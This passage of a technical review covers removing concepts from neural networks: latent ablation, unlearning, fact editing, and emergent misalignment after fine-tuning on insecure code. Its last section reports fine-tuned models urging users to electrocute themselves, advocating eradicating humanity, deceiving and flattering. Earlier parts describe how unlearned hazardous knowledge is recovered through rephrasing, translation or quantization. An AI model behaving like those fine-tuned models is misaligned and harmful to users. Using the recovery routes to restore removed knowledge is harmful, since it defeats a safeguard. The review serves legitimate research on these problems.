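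*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents another approach, which erases the concept while keeping the wanted label's covariance with the activations. He and colleagues tested a method of this kind and retrained linear readers on the edited activations. These readers scored within 0.009 of those trained after LEACE. A cruder method subtracts the average difference associated with a tube from each X-ray's activations. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, this made the tube easier to detect than it was in the original activations.

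### Removing latents from language models

Sparse autoencoders allow someone to remove a concept without labels for it. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, demonstrated this with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. SHIFT then takes four steps:

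1. Find the latents that contribute most to the classifier's answers. There were 67.
2. Read examples of the text that activates each one, and judge whether it has anything to do with the task. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, many of them related to gender.
3. Set those latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

The test biographies had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy among these four groups.

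| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column gives the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored as guesses about gender, so 50% is ideal. The researchers chose the 55 neurons using the balanced data, which gave the neuron comparison an unfair advantage, but it still did much worse. People could make little sense of individual neurons, so they couldn't choose which ones to remove by interpreting them.

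A follow-up, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), found that removing latents only from the embedding, the first step, which turns each token into a vector, raised accuracy from 59% to 86%. Using 16 autoencoders throughout the model raised it to 88%, and a single autoencoder of a newer type reached 90%. This was a fairly easy case, because most of the unwanted signal probably came from individual words such as "she", which are easier to isolate than a body of knowledge.

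In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from Google's Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and, to exclude lucky guesses, kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for the first model.

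One latent responded to text about natural selection and adaptation, with a peak activation of about 10.9. Setting it to zero left the model more than 99% sure of the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model's confidence began to fall when the latent was set to between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model was more than 99% sure of a wrong answer. The loss on ordinary web text barely rose. When the answer options were reordered, the model now got 19 of the 24 versions wrong, about what random guessing would give, though for other latents and questions the number wrong ranged from 2 to 24.

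Clamping the latent to −20 sets it to almost twice its peak value, in the opposite direction. This adds a large signal that normal text never produces, which is quite different from removing a feature. The clamp also changes only the model's activations, so the knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who can run the model without the clamp gets it back. Farrell and colleagues therefore see a use for the method mainly where outsiders can reach a model only through its developer's servers.

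### Moving the neighbours

Changing the activation along one direction also changes the readings of features whose directions overlap with it. If a steering edit adds c times a direction d to the activation, the reading along another feature's direction w changes by c(d · w). If the overlap d · w is 0.3, that reading changes by 0.3c. An overlap that large would be extremely unlikely between random directions in a wide layer, but the directions for related concepts are not random and can overlap more.

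Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured the side effects of moving words along a single direction, using 28 scales such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. They found each direction by averaging the vector differences within ten pairs of antonyms. They then moved the vectors for individual words along one scale, by 35% of the vector's length, and asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind. These side effects were proportional to the overlap between the two directions.

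In a survey, people's ratings of the same words had much the same correlations between scales as the model's scores. Three underlying dimensions captured 40–55% of the variation in those scores. Rescaling the vectors to separate the directions reduces the side effects, but it lowered the match with human ratings by about 20%. Some of the overlap therefore seems to be part of what the model has learned about the words, so removing "beautiful" without affecting "kind" would make its representation of them less accurate. These experiments edited only the vectors for individual words, and later layers may behave differently.

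*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that erasing a concept from an image generator also worsened pictures of concepts that look like it, often appear with it or belong to the same broader category, and left visible artifacts in some of them. The erasure methods it tested mostly change the weights, but editing activations can cause artifacts too. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier experiments, that steering with latents can do this by pushing activations outside their normal range.

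### When the target survives

Removing a component can also do too little, because other components may compensate for it. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". In the small language model GPT-2, three attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, help to produce the right name. In the intact model, the right name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads reduces this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

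When part of a network is switched off, other parts sometimes compensate, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports it in the language model Chinchilla 7B, where knocking out one attention layer made another increase its effect. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training and might teach a network to cope with losses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually partial, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcompensated. Some of it came from the final normalization step, which rescales the activations and so increases the effect of the remaining parts when one is missing.

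It is unclear whether any part of the network switches on to make the repair. Ahmad and colleagues think that the compensating parts were already active and partly cancelling the signal. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts half of what the first one adds, for a net contribution of 2. Deleting the first neuron also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. The network appears to have repaired half the damage, even though no part of it switched on in response.

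One study examined four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in small steps and measured how 81 later components responded. The contributions of 68 components changed linearly with the signal; 52 of these counteracted the signal and 16 passed it on. A component that switches on only after a loss would instead stay flat and then rise. But the researchers chose the 81 components because their weights pointed to words about truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for a whole network. The linear relationship also holds only within the normal range of activations.

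Gong and colleagues describe the eight GPT-2 heads as dormant backups, while Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit behaved as counterweights. A backup is a second source of the feature, so removing the feature means removing the backup too, whereas a counterweight only makes the deleted part look less important than it was. Either way, the size of the effect from deleting a part is a poor measure of what the part contributed.

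*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from other components. Rounding the weights of selected heads to 4 bits in a smaller model also caused repair, so repair can occur without any deletion.

Switching off parts of a model may have little effect because the researcher picked the wrong parts. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained small models on insecure code labelled with warnings not to use it, and they learned to write such code anyway. Four latents were unusually active when the models wrote it. Clamping all four to zero left the rate of insecure code at 88%, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. But multiplying them by two or five had no significant effect either. If the latents were one of several causes, strengthening them should probably have changed the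 rate, so they may only have accompanied the behaviour. Retraining the model with the latents held at zero did eliminate the behaviour.

### When the label doesn't fit

A latent's label can also be broader or narrower than what the latent detects. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder divides one feature among several latents. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tests this with the first letters of words. A probe limited to one latent detected words beginning with L much less well than a probe that could use two, but for N a second latent added little. Zeroing only the best L latent would therefore leave part of the feature in place.

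Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network represents "lion" as an animal direction plus a direction for starting with L. The autoencoder could use a latent for each, or one "lion" latent that combines both. Training rewards the second option because it uses fewer latents. The latent that researchers labelled "starts with L" then stays off for "lion". Setting it to zero removes the first-letter information from "lemon" but not from "lion", and removing the "lion" latent unintentionally removes first-letter information too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption more generally as a broad concept's latent failing to activate on part of a narrower concept within it.

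*A is for Absorption* finds more feature absorption in autoencoders that have more latents or use fewer at a time. Adding latents is the usual way to separate features that share a latent, but it can make absorption worse.

An accurate label for a latent may not be enough to predict what removing it does. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few latents had the same effect each time. Latents tied to facts, such as the country a city is in, tended to vary in a few regular ways. Those tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had effects scattered in all directions, which makes sense if the word to copy is different every time.

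### Controls for a claim of clean removal

Almost any intervention does some harm, so a removal should be compared with random removals of the same size. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, and separately deleted the same number of random directions. The figures are the loss in bits per byte of text, and SAL is an earlier erasure method.

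| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 |
| Word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The random deletions did almost no harm, so the damage is specific to the directions that carry parts of speech. LEACE probably disrupted other processing too, because after the erasure Pythia 6.9B predicted text worse than a method that uses only how common each token is. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still have predicted from those frequencies.

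A control that removes the same number of random directions can remove much less of the signal. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three attention heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the real set in damage done, change in the model's output and depth in the network. Their method for finding backup heads scored about 0.94 with the real set and 0.40 with the matched sets, where 0.5 is guessing.

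Random replacements can also show that a method works for a different reason than assumed. Farrell and colleagues used the biology latents only as detectors, clamping a random latent to a negative value whenever one of them became active. In Gemma 2 2B, this unlearned much less and raised the loss more than clamping the biology latents themselves. It worked just as well in the older Gemma 2B, so the direction hardly mattered there, and any large disturbance on biology text may have been enough.

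Testing an edit at only one strength can mislead in either direction. With the bat question, a test at zero would suggest that the latent was irrelevant, while a test at −20 would suggest that it controlled the answer. At much larger values, the loss on web text rose by several orders of magnitude, though it remained small. Plotting the target behavior and the side effects over the whole range shows whether any strengths change the target without side effects. When the edit goes through a sparse autoencoder, the baseline should be the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, as in Hoang and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, the measured effect will include reconstruction errors.

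Off-target tests should concentrate on the features most likely to be damaged. These can first be identified by how much their directions overlap with the target's, and Kozlowski and colleagues' results suggest that this overlap also predicts which features are damaged most. Several kinds of test are needed because they can favor different methods. At similar levels of unlearning, intervening on Farrell and colleagues' latents reduced performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than a method that changes the weights, but did less harm to the model's predictions of web text. Removal of the target also needs more than one test. He and colleagues' linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the X-rays used to fit LEACE, as the mathematics guarantees, but a small neural network could still detect the tube on new X-rays.

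## Unlearning a subject or overwriting facts in a trained model

Farrell and colleagues clamped biology latents, which left the biology knowledge in the model's weights. Unlearning and knowledge editing instead change the weights. Unlearning trains the model further until it loses a whole subject, while editing calculates a small weight change that replaces one fact with another. Every later input passes through the altered weights, including inputs unrelated to the change.

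### The model that never saw the data

To measure the damage, researchers must decide how the unlearned model should behave. The natural reference is a model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Because the starting weights are random, retraining could produce many slightly different models. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) formally defines unlearning as exact if it produces the same models with the same probabilities as retraining. This is almost never possible for large models, so researchers accept approximate unlearning, in which the two sets of probabilities differ by no more than a chosen amount.

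When unlearning is judged against a model retrained without the unwanted data, some lost abilities don't count as damage. Yoon and colleagues consider a company that trains its model on mathematics solutions it had no permission to use. The solutions make the model better at mathematics in general, not just on the problems they cover. If the company later has to unlearn them, faithful unlearning must also remove that improvement, because a retrained model would never have had it.

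Suppose the original model solves 60% of new problems and a model retrained without the forbidden solutions solves 45%. An unlearned model that also solves 45% has lost 15 points without any collateral damage. If it solves 40%, it has lost 5 points too many. If it solves 58%, it retains most of the influence of the forbidden solutions, although it would rank best in a comparison with the original model alone.

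An unlearned model is compared with one retrained without the forget set, so it should sometimes still know a fact from that set. If the fact also appears in documents that the company may keep, the retrained model would know it, and an unlearned model that doesn't has been damaged.

Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model for each unlearning request. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes for the retrained model, such as a copy saved before the disputed data was added, or two smaller models, one trained with that data and one without. The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks include a retrained model, which is practical because their forget sets belong to a small final round of training.

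Many removals have no reference for judging damage, even in principle. A developer who wants a model to stop helping people build bombs isn't trying to remove particular documents, and has to decide whether the model may still explain ordinary chemistry. That decision determines whether losing the chemistry counts as damage. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the removal of specified data, but most researchers also use it for removals like this one.

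### Training against a subject

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text by raising the probability of each of its tokens, and gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. If P is the probability that the model gives to a forgotten answer, it minimises

average of log P

This procedure has no built-in stopping point. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 0.9. Lowering it to 0.001 reduces log P by 6.8, and the model will almost never give that answer. Lowering it from 0.001 to one in a billion reduces log P by another 13.8, about twice as much, although no user would notice the difference. Training therefore keeps making large changes long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and its other abilities can collapse.

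*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a replacement known as NPO. It starts from a training method that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps only the rejected half. With P₀ as the original model's probability for the answer and β as a positive setting, often close to 1, NPO minimises

average of (2/β) × log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the stability of training to this limit. In the same example with β = 1, the first step lowers the loss by 1.38 and the second by 0.002, so training pushes the answer's probability down much less once the answer is unlikely. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out that NPO approaches gradient ascent as β shrinks towards zero.

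Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone cause harm with biology, chemistry or computers. It has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and draw a random direction u of length 1, which then stays fixed.
2. On forget text, train the layer's activation h towards cu, where c is a fixed number. The forget loss is the average of ‖h − cu‖², the squared distance between the two.
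3. On retain text, hold h close to h₀, the activation that the original model produced. The retain loss is the average of ‖h − h₀‖².
4. Minimise the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, changing the weights of only a few layers. A larger α protects the retain text more.

Later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless vector whatever the forget text was about, so the model can't make use of it.

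Developers often add a term for the retain set to gradient ascent and NPO too. None of these methods is designed to match a model retrained without the data. Such a model would assign the removed text a moderately low probability, while gradient ascent pushes that probability as low as possible, and RMU produces activations that ordinary training would not. The retain terms protect performance only on text that resembles the retain set.

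### How far the damage spreads

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured the effects of unlearning beyond the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics.

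Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity to an average of 5.20 times its earlier value on the forget set, 3.80 times on the same topic and 2.42 times on distant topics. On Qwen, the forget-set average was 12.85 times. Two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, raised forget-set perplexity to only 1.05–1.65 times its earlier value. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own earlier predictions with the memorised tokens made less likely. Both methods caused less damage than gradient ascent but also less forgetting, and gradient ascent had no penalty for changes on a retain set.

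To compare damage at different strengths, Su and colleagues use a collateral damage ratio:

ratio = log(perplexity after ÷ before, on other text) ÷ log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means no damage to the other text, and 1 means as much damage as to the target. For gradient ascent on Llama, the average figures give log 3.80 ÷ log 5.20 = 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for distant ones. By this measure, gradient ascent damaged unrelated subjects more than half as much as the intended one. A model retrained without the 50 passages would have lost almost nothing on unrelated subjects, because the passages are a tiny part of the training data. It would probably also have kept most of the facts in the passages, because Wikipedia's facts usually appear elsewhere too.

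Perplexity overstates how much knowledge disappeared. In a multiple-choice test on the same passages, without access to the text, Llama's accuracy after gradient ascent fell from 61.4% to 52.1% on the forget set, from 57.9% to 54.3% on the same topic, and from 59.0% to 56.2% on distant topics. Even the targeted facts mostly survived, though the model may have recognized some answers only when they were listed as options, as pruned models often do.

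Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage ratio before unlearning. They described each pair of forget and test sets with 80 numbers, including measures of text length and vocabulary, and the distance between the sets' average embeddings from a separate small model. Greater distance between the two sets was the strongest predictor of low damage.

Three statistical models were fitted to these numbers, and each was then tested on a topic left out of its training. The best of the three explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in the damage ratio, depending on the language model and unlearning method. In a test on another topic, the three differed widely, explaining between 26% and 75% of the variation for gradient ascent on Qwen.

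This forecast had to be trained on 90 finished unlearning runs on the same model with the same method, so it would save work mainly for someone who expects to unlearn many subjects from one model. Su and colleagues didn't test RMU, which intervenes at a different point and may spread damage differently.

Standard benchmarks can miss collateral damage from unlearning. Ko and colleagues (2025), as cited by Su and colleagues, found that scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, can stay high after unlearning has destroyed knowledge the model was meant to keep. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a collapse in one barely changes the overall score.

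### Which facts come back

Unlearning can also leave the targeted material in the model. Yoon and colleagues list ways other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material, such as rephrasing the question, asking in another language or training the model briefly on something harmless. Quantization can also recover it, probably because unlearning often moves weights by less than a rounding step. With a step of 0.1, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.32 to 0.34 still rounds to 0.3.

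In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) asked whether entanglement predicts which facts return after unlearning. For the Harry Potter novels, they built a network of 1,296 characters, places and objects, linked by how often they appear in the same chapter. They built a similar network for US senators from Wikipedia. A question gets a higher entanglement score the more of these names it contains and the closer they are to the network's central figures. They then unlearned each subject from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters.

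Before unlearning, the models were more likely to recall better-connected facts, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between connection score and recall. The relationship afterwards depended on the method. Overwriting the subject by training the model to give generic continuations left the correlation positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, so better-connected facts were still more likely to leak. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on other text made the correlation negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, in all eight combinations of subject and model.

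Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. Overwriting would change only the model's outputs and leave the weights that encode the facts largely intact.

These correlations are weak, though. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in recall. The score also reflects the question's wording as much as the fact. When the researchers rewrote low-scoring questions to include more names, recall after overwriting rose from 11% to 69%, perhaps because the names worked as hints. But hints can't fully explain the effect of rewriting, because the same change lowered recall after gradient ascent from 13% to 4%.

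### Nearby concepts in image generators

The loss of neighbouring concepts is easiest to see in image generators, because a classifier can check what each picture contains. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* derives a minimum amount of damage from the overlap between concepts and compares 13 unlearning methods on one generator. Each method removed five concepts, one at a time. The table shows the average percentage of requests for a removed concept that no longer produced it, and how much of the original performance remained on neighbouring concepts, such as donkeys after the removal of horses, and on unrelated ones.

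| Method | Target removed | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

No method removed more than 90% of the target while keeping more than 80% of the neighbours. With some of the gentler methods, prompts that don't name the target could also still produce it. For example, a request for a jockey at a racetrack can still produce a horse.

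The minimum damage comes from a formula:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here γ is the average shift in the activations of other concepts, and κ is the share of the target's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and L limits how quickly a picture's content can change as the activations move. With equally thorough removal, the formula requires a shift 0.89/0.27 = 3.3 times as large for dogs as for castles. STEREO, which removed both completely, shifted the neighbours' activations 3.4 times as far for dogs as for castles. With only two concepts, the close match could be luck, but the shifts for cats, horses and bears were also far larger than the one for castles.

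The theorem is less secure than the measurements. It averages over all the other concepts in the model, and it assumes that if a large share of the target overlaps with other concepts, removing the target also affects a large share of everything else. If a generator can produce a thousand concepts and horses overlap with only six, removing horses could change the average very little and still ruin the generator's ability to produce donkeys. Guaranteeing a minimum amount of damage to the neighbouring concepts alone would need a different proof.

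### How an edit to one fact reaches others

Editing a fact is a much smaller operation than unlearning a subject, and simple enough that one can calculate its side effects. The standard account concerns the feed-forward part of a language model's layers, which has two weight matrices with a simple function between them. When the model reads "the Eiffel Tower is located in", the first matrix helps produce a vector called the key, which represents the subject and the question about it. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key k to produce a value v = Wk, which encodes the answer "Paris".

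To change the answer, an editor wants a new matrix that gives a new value v for this key and disturbs the other keys as little as possible. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, start from the solution that the editing method ROME uses:

new W = W + δ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The vector δ = v − Wk is the difference between the wanted value v and the current value Wk. The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys of the facts already stored. The change to W is a rank-one update, so it responds to only one direction in the keys and adds only multiples of δ to the output.

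Multiplying the change by the key of some other fact gives the interference. If kᵢ is the edited key and kⱼ the other one, the value of fact j moves by

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) × δ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

A coefficient of 0 leaves fact j unchanged, and a coefficient of 1 gives it the whole change meant for fact i. The coefficient is 0 only if the two facts' keys are at right angles after whitening, which rescales the keys by C^(−1/2) so that the stored keys vary equally in all directions.

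A small example shows what whitening can repair. Each key has two numbers and each value has one. Fact 1 has the key (1, 0) and fact 2 has the key (0.6, 0.8), so the keys overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. The weights are (1, 1), which gives fact 1 a value of 1 and fact 2 a value of 1.4. Raising fact 1's value to 3 requires a change of δ = 2.

If these are the only two facts, C⁻¹k₁ is (1, −0.75) and p(k₁, k₂) = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The new weights are (3, −0.5), and fact 2 keeps its exact value even though the keys overlap. If a third fact with the key (0.6, −0.8) is added, interference is unavoidable because there are three keys in only two dimensions. Both p(k₁, k₂) and p(k₁, k₃) are then 0.6, so the values of facts 2 and 3 each change by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

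| | Before | Edit that allows for facts 1 and 2 | Edit that allows for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 1) | (3, −0.5) | (3, 1) |
| Fact 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fact 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Fact 3 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The interference appears only when there are more keys than dimensions, which is another case of superposition. An edit that ignores fact 3 damages it twice as much as one that accounts for it, so the choice of facts used to compute C matters as much as the formula.

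Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 facts in 11 language models and found nonzero coefficients in every layer. Most were close to zero but a few were large, and larger models had fewer large ones. In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the coefficient between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00, so changing one man's native language to French there would change the other's too. The researchers attributed this to related meanings, as both men were native Russian speakers. The spelling may matter more, since the names end alike and the first layer has processed little of the wider context. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had a coefficient of 1.00.

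Small coefficients add up over many edits. Suppose a typical coefficient is 0.02 and every edit has a δ of the same length. If the disturbances point in random directions, 2,000 edits move an unedited fact by about 0.02 × √2000 ≈ 0.9 times that length, nearly as much as a deliberate edit would. If they all point the same way, the total is 0.02 × 2000 = 40 times that length. Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

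### Editing where nothing else is stored

A natural reply is to confine edits to directions that the other facts don't use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, did this in three steps:

1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀, as a sample of what the model should keep.
2. Find the directions in which these keys have almost no length, and build a matrix P that projects onto them.
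3. Replace each change Δ by ΔP. Since PK₀ is nearly zero, (W + ΔP)K₀ is nearly WK₀, and the sampled facts keep their values.

A further term protects the facts edited earlier.

This is consistent with the formula of Hu and colleagues. If the stored keys have almost no component along some direction, C⁻¹ is very large along it, and p falls towards zero for any edited key that has a component there. Superposition makes interference unavoidable only if the stored keys fill the whole space. They do in the two-dimensional example, so AlphaEdit could change nothing there.

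Suppose the same example has a third dimension that facts 2 and 3 don't use, and the key of fact 1 is (1, 0, 0.1). The edit can then change only the third weight, which has to go from 0 to 20 to raise fact 1 from 1 to 3. Facts 2 and 3 don't change, but the output for an unsampled input with 0.05 in the third place rises by 1. Fang and colleagues limit the size of the change, which reduces this risk but can leave an edit incomplete.

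The method was tested by inserting 2,000 false facts into LLaMA3 8B, 100 at a time. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The neighbouring facts are about similar subjects, and their answers should not change.

| | Successful edits | Neighbouring facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT (extends ROME to many facts at once) | 65.7% | 51.6% |
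| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit is clearly better. The model's scores on six general language tests held steady through 3,000 edits, but those tests missed a large loss in accuracy on neighbouring facts. That accuracy fell from 89.5% to 67.9% on a test where guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the model kept 45% of its original margin above chance. On a second dataset, where the neighbours are unrelated questions, accuracy on them did not fall.

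*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated these experiments and got nearly the same success rates and neighbour scores after 2,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, the success rate was 48–49% in all four models, no better than guessing. After 10,000, Llama3-8B's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1.

Each edit uses up some of the unused directions, so they may run out, but that can't explain why GPT-J's score fell from 99.8% at 2,000 edits to 48.3% at 5,000 and then rose to 97.8% at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the test. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores looked excellent, and couldn't tell whether the editing or the published code was responsible.

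*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) applied the same idea to unlearning dangerous knowledge of computer security. It identified the directions that matter for harmless security questions and let gradient ascent change only the model's response to the other directions. In the layers concerned, 8% of the dimensions held 95% of the variation in the harmless questions' activations, which seemed to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

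In practice, the supposedly free directions were of little use. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on the WMDP security questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 17.9% to 1.5%, so the training mostly changed its willingness to answer. In IBM's Granite-4.2-3B, accuracy on the security questions fell further, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but accuracy on MMLU also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%, so those directions evidently encoded much of the model's general knowledge. Granite still answered 99.8% of the harmless security questions, but that test did not check whether the answers were correct.

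### Whether it helps to locate the fact first

ROME and its successors are based on the idea that an editing method should find where a fact is stored and change the weights there. The usual way to find the location is causal tracing. A researcher scrambles the subject's name so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activation in one place at a time. The fact is presumed to be stored in the places where this brings the answer back.

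*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tests whether editing a fact works better in the layers where causal tracing locates it. The choice of layer affects how well an edit succeeds, but after accounting for the layer, the tracing results explain at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in success. The result was similar across several editing methods and versions of the task, and when edits changed five layers instead of one.

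An edit can work at many places in the network, regardless of where the old answer is stored, possibly because it adds a new signal instead of deleting the old one. Later layers receive the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, so a strong enough signal for the new answer can outweigh the old one. The overwritten fact could then remain in the weights, as it may after unlearning by overwriting.

Locating the target hasn't prevented collateral damage in image generators either. TRUST changes only the neurons that respond to the unwanted concept, yet performance on neighbouring concepts still fell by nearly a quarter. If the same neurons are used to generate horses and donkeys, changing them to remove horses will also affect donkeys, however precisely those neurons were identified.

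Finding the right key does matter, because an edit has to respond to the right input. Suresh and Hariharan applied AlphaEdit to five newer models. On Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8% of edits succeeded, and the score on neighbouring facts fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Phi-3 and Gemma 2, only 49% and 45% of edits succeeded. They suspect that Phi-3's merged weight matrices led the method to the wrong keys, and that a rescaling step after Gemma's feed-forward layers distorted the change.

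Identifying the knowledge to preserve has helped more than locating the knowledge to remove. AlphaEdit's projection depends on the keys of the retained facts, and the same projection also improved MEMIT and two other editing methods. The projection requires a sample of everything worth keeping, and it gives little protection to neighbouring facts that the sample represents poorly.

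## Changing one behavioural trait and shifting others

Editing one fact can change others with overlapping keys, and unlearning a subject tends to damage related ones. Behavioural traits such as honesty and carefulness also change together, and these effects can spread much further. For example, training a language model to do one thing badly can make it behave badly on subjects the training didn't cover.

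### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task "emergent misalignment".

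A second model measures misalignment by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

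Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests for it as security course material. This model showed little of the broad misalignment, so the spread seems to depend on the intention behind the code. However, framing may not affect the narrow habit of writing insecure code. Small models that Enkhbayar trained on code with warning labels wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained without the warnings and 16.7% for models not trained on the code.

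The difference between the effects of malicious and educational code is also unreliable. In Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and educational code 4.5–8.0% of the time.

### Results on newer models

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

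shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deceptive answers rises from 50% to 75%, its shift is 0.5, because the rise is half the remaining distance to 100%.

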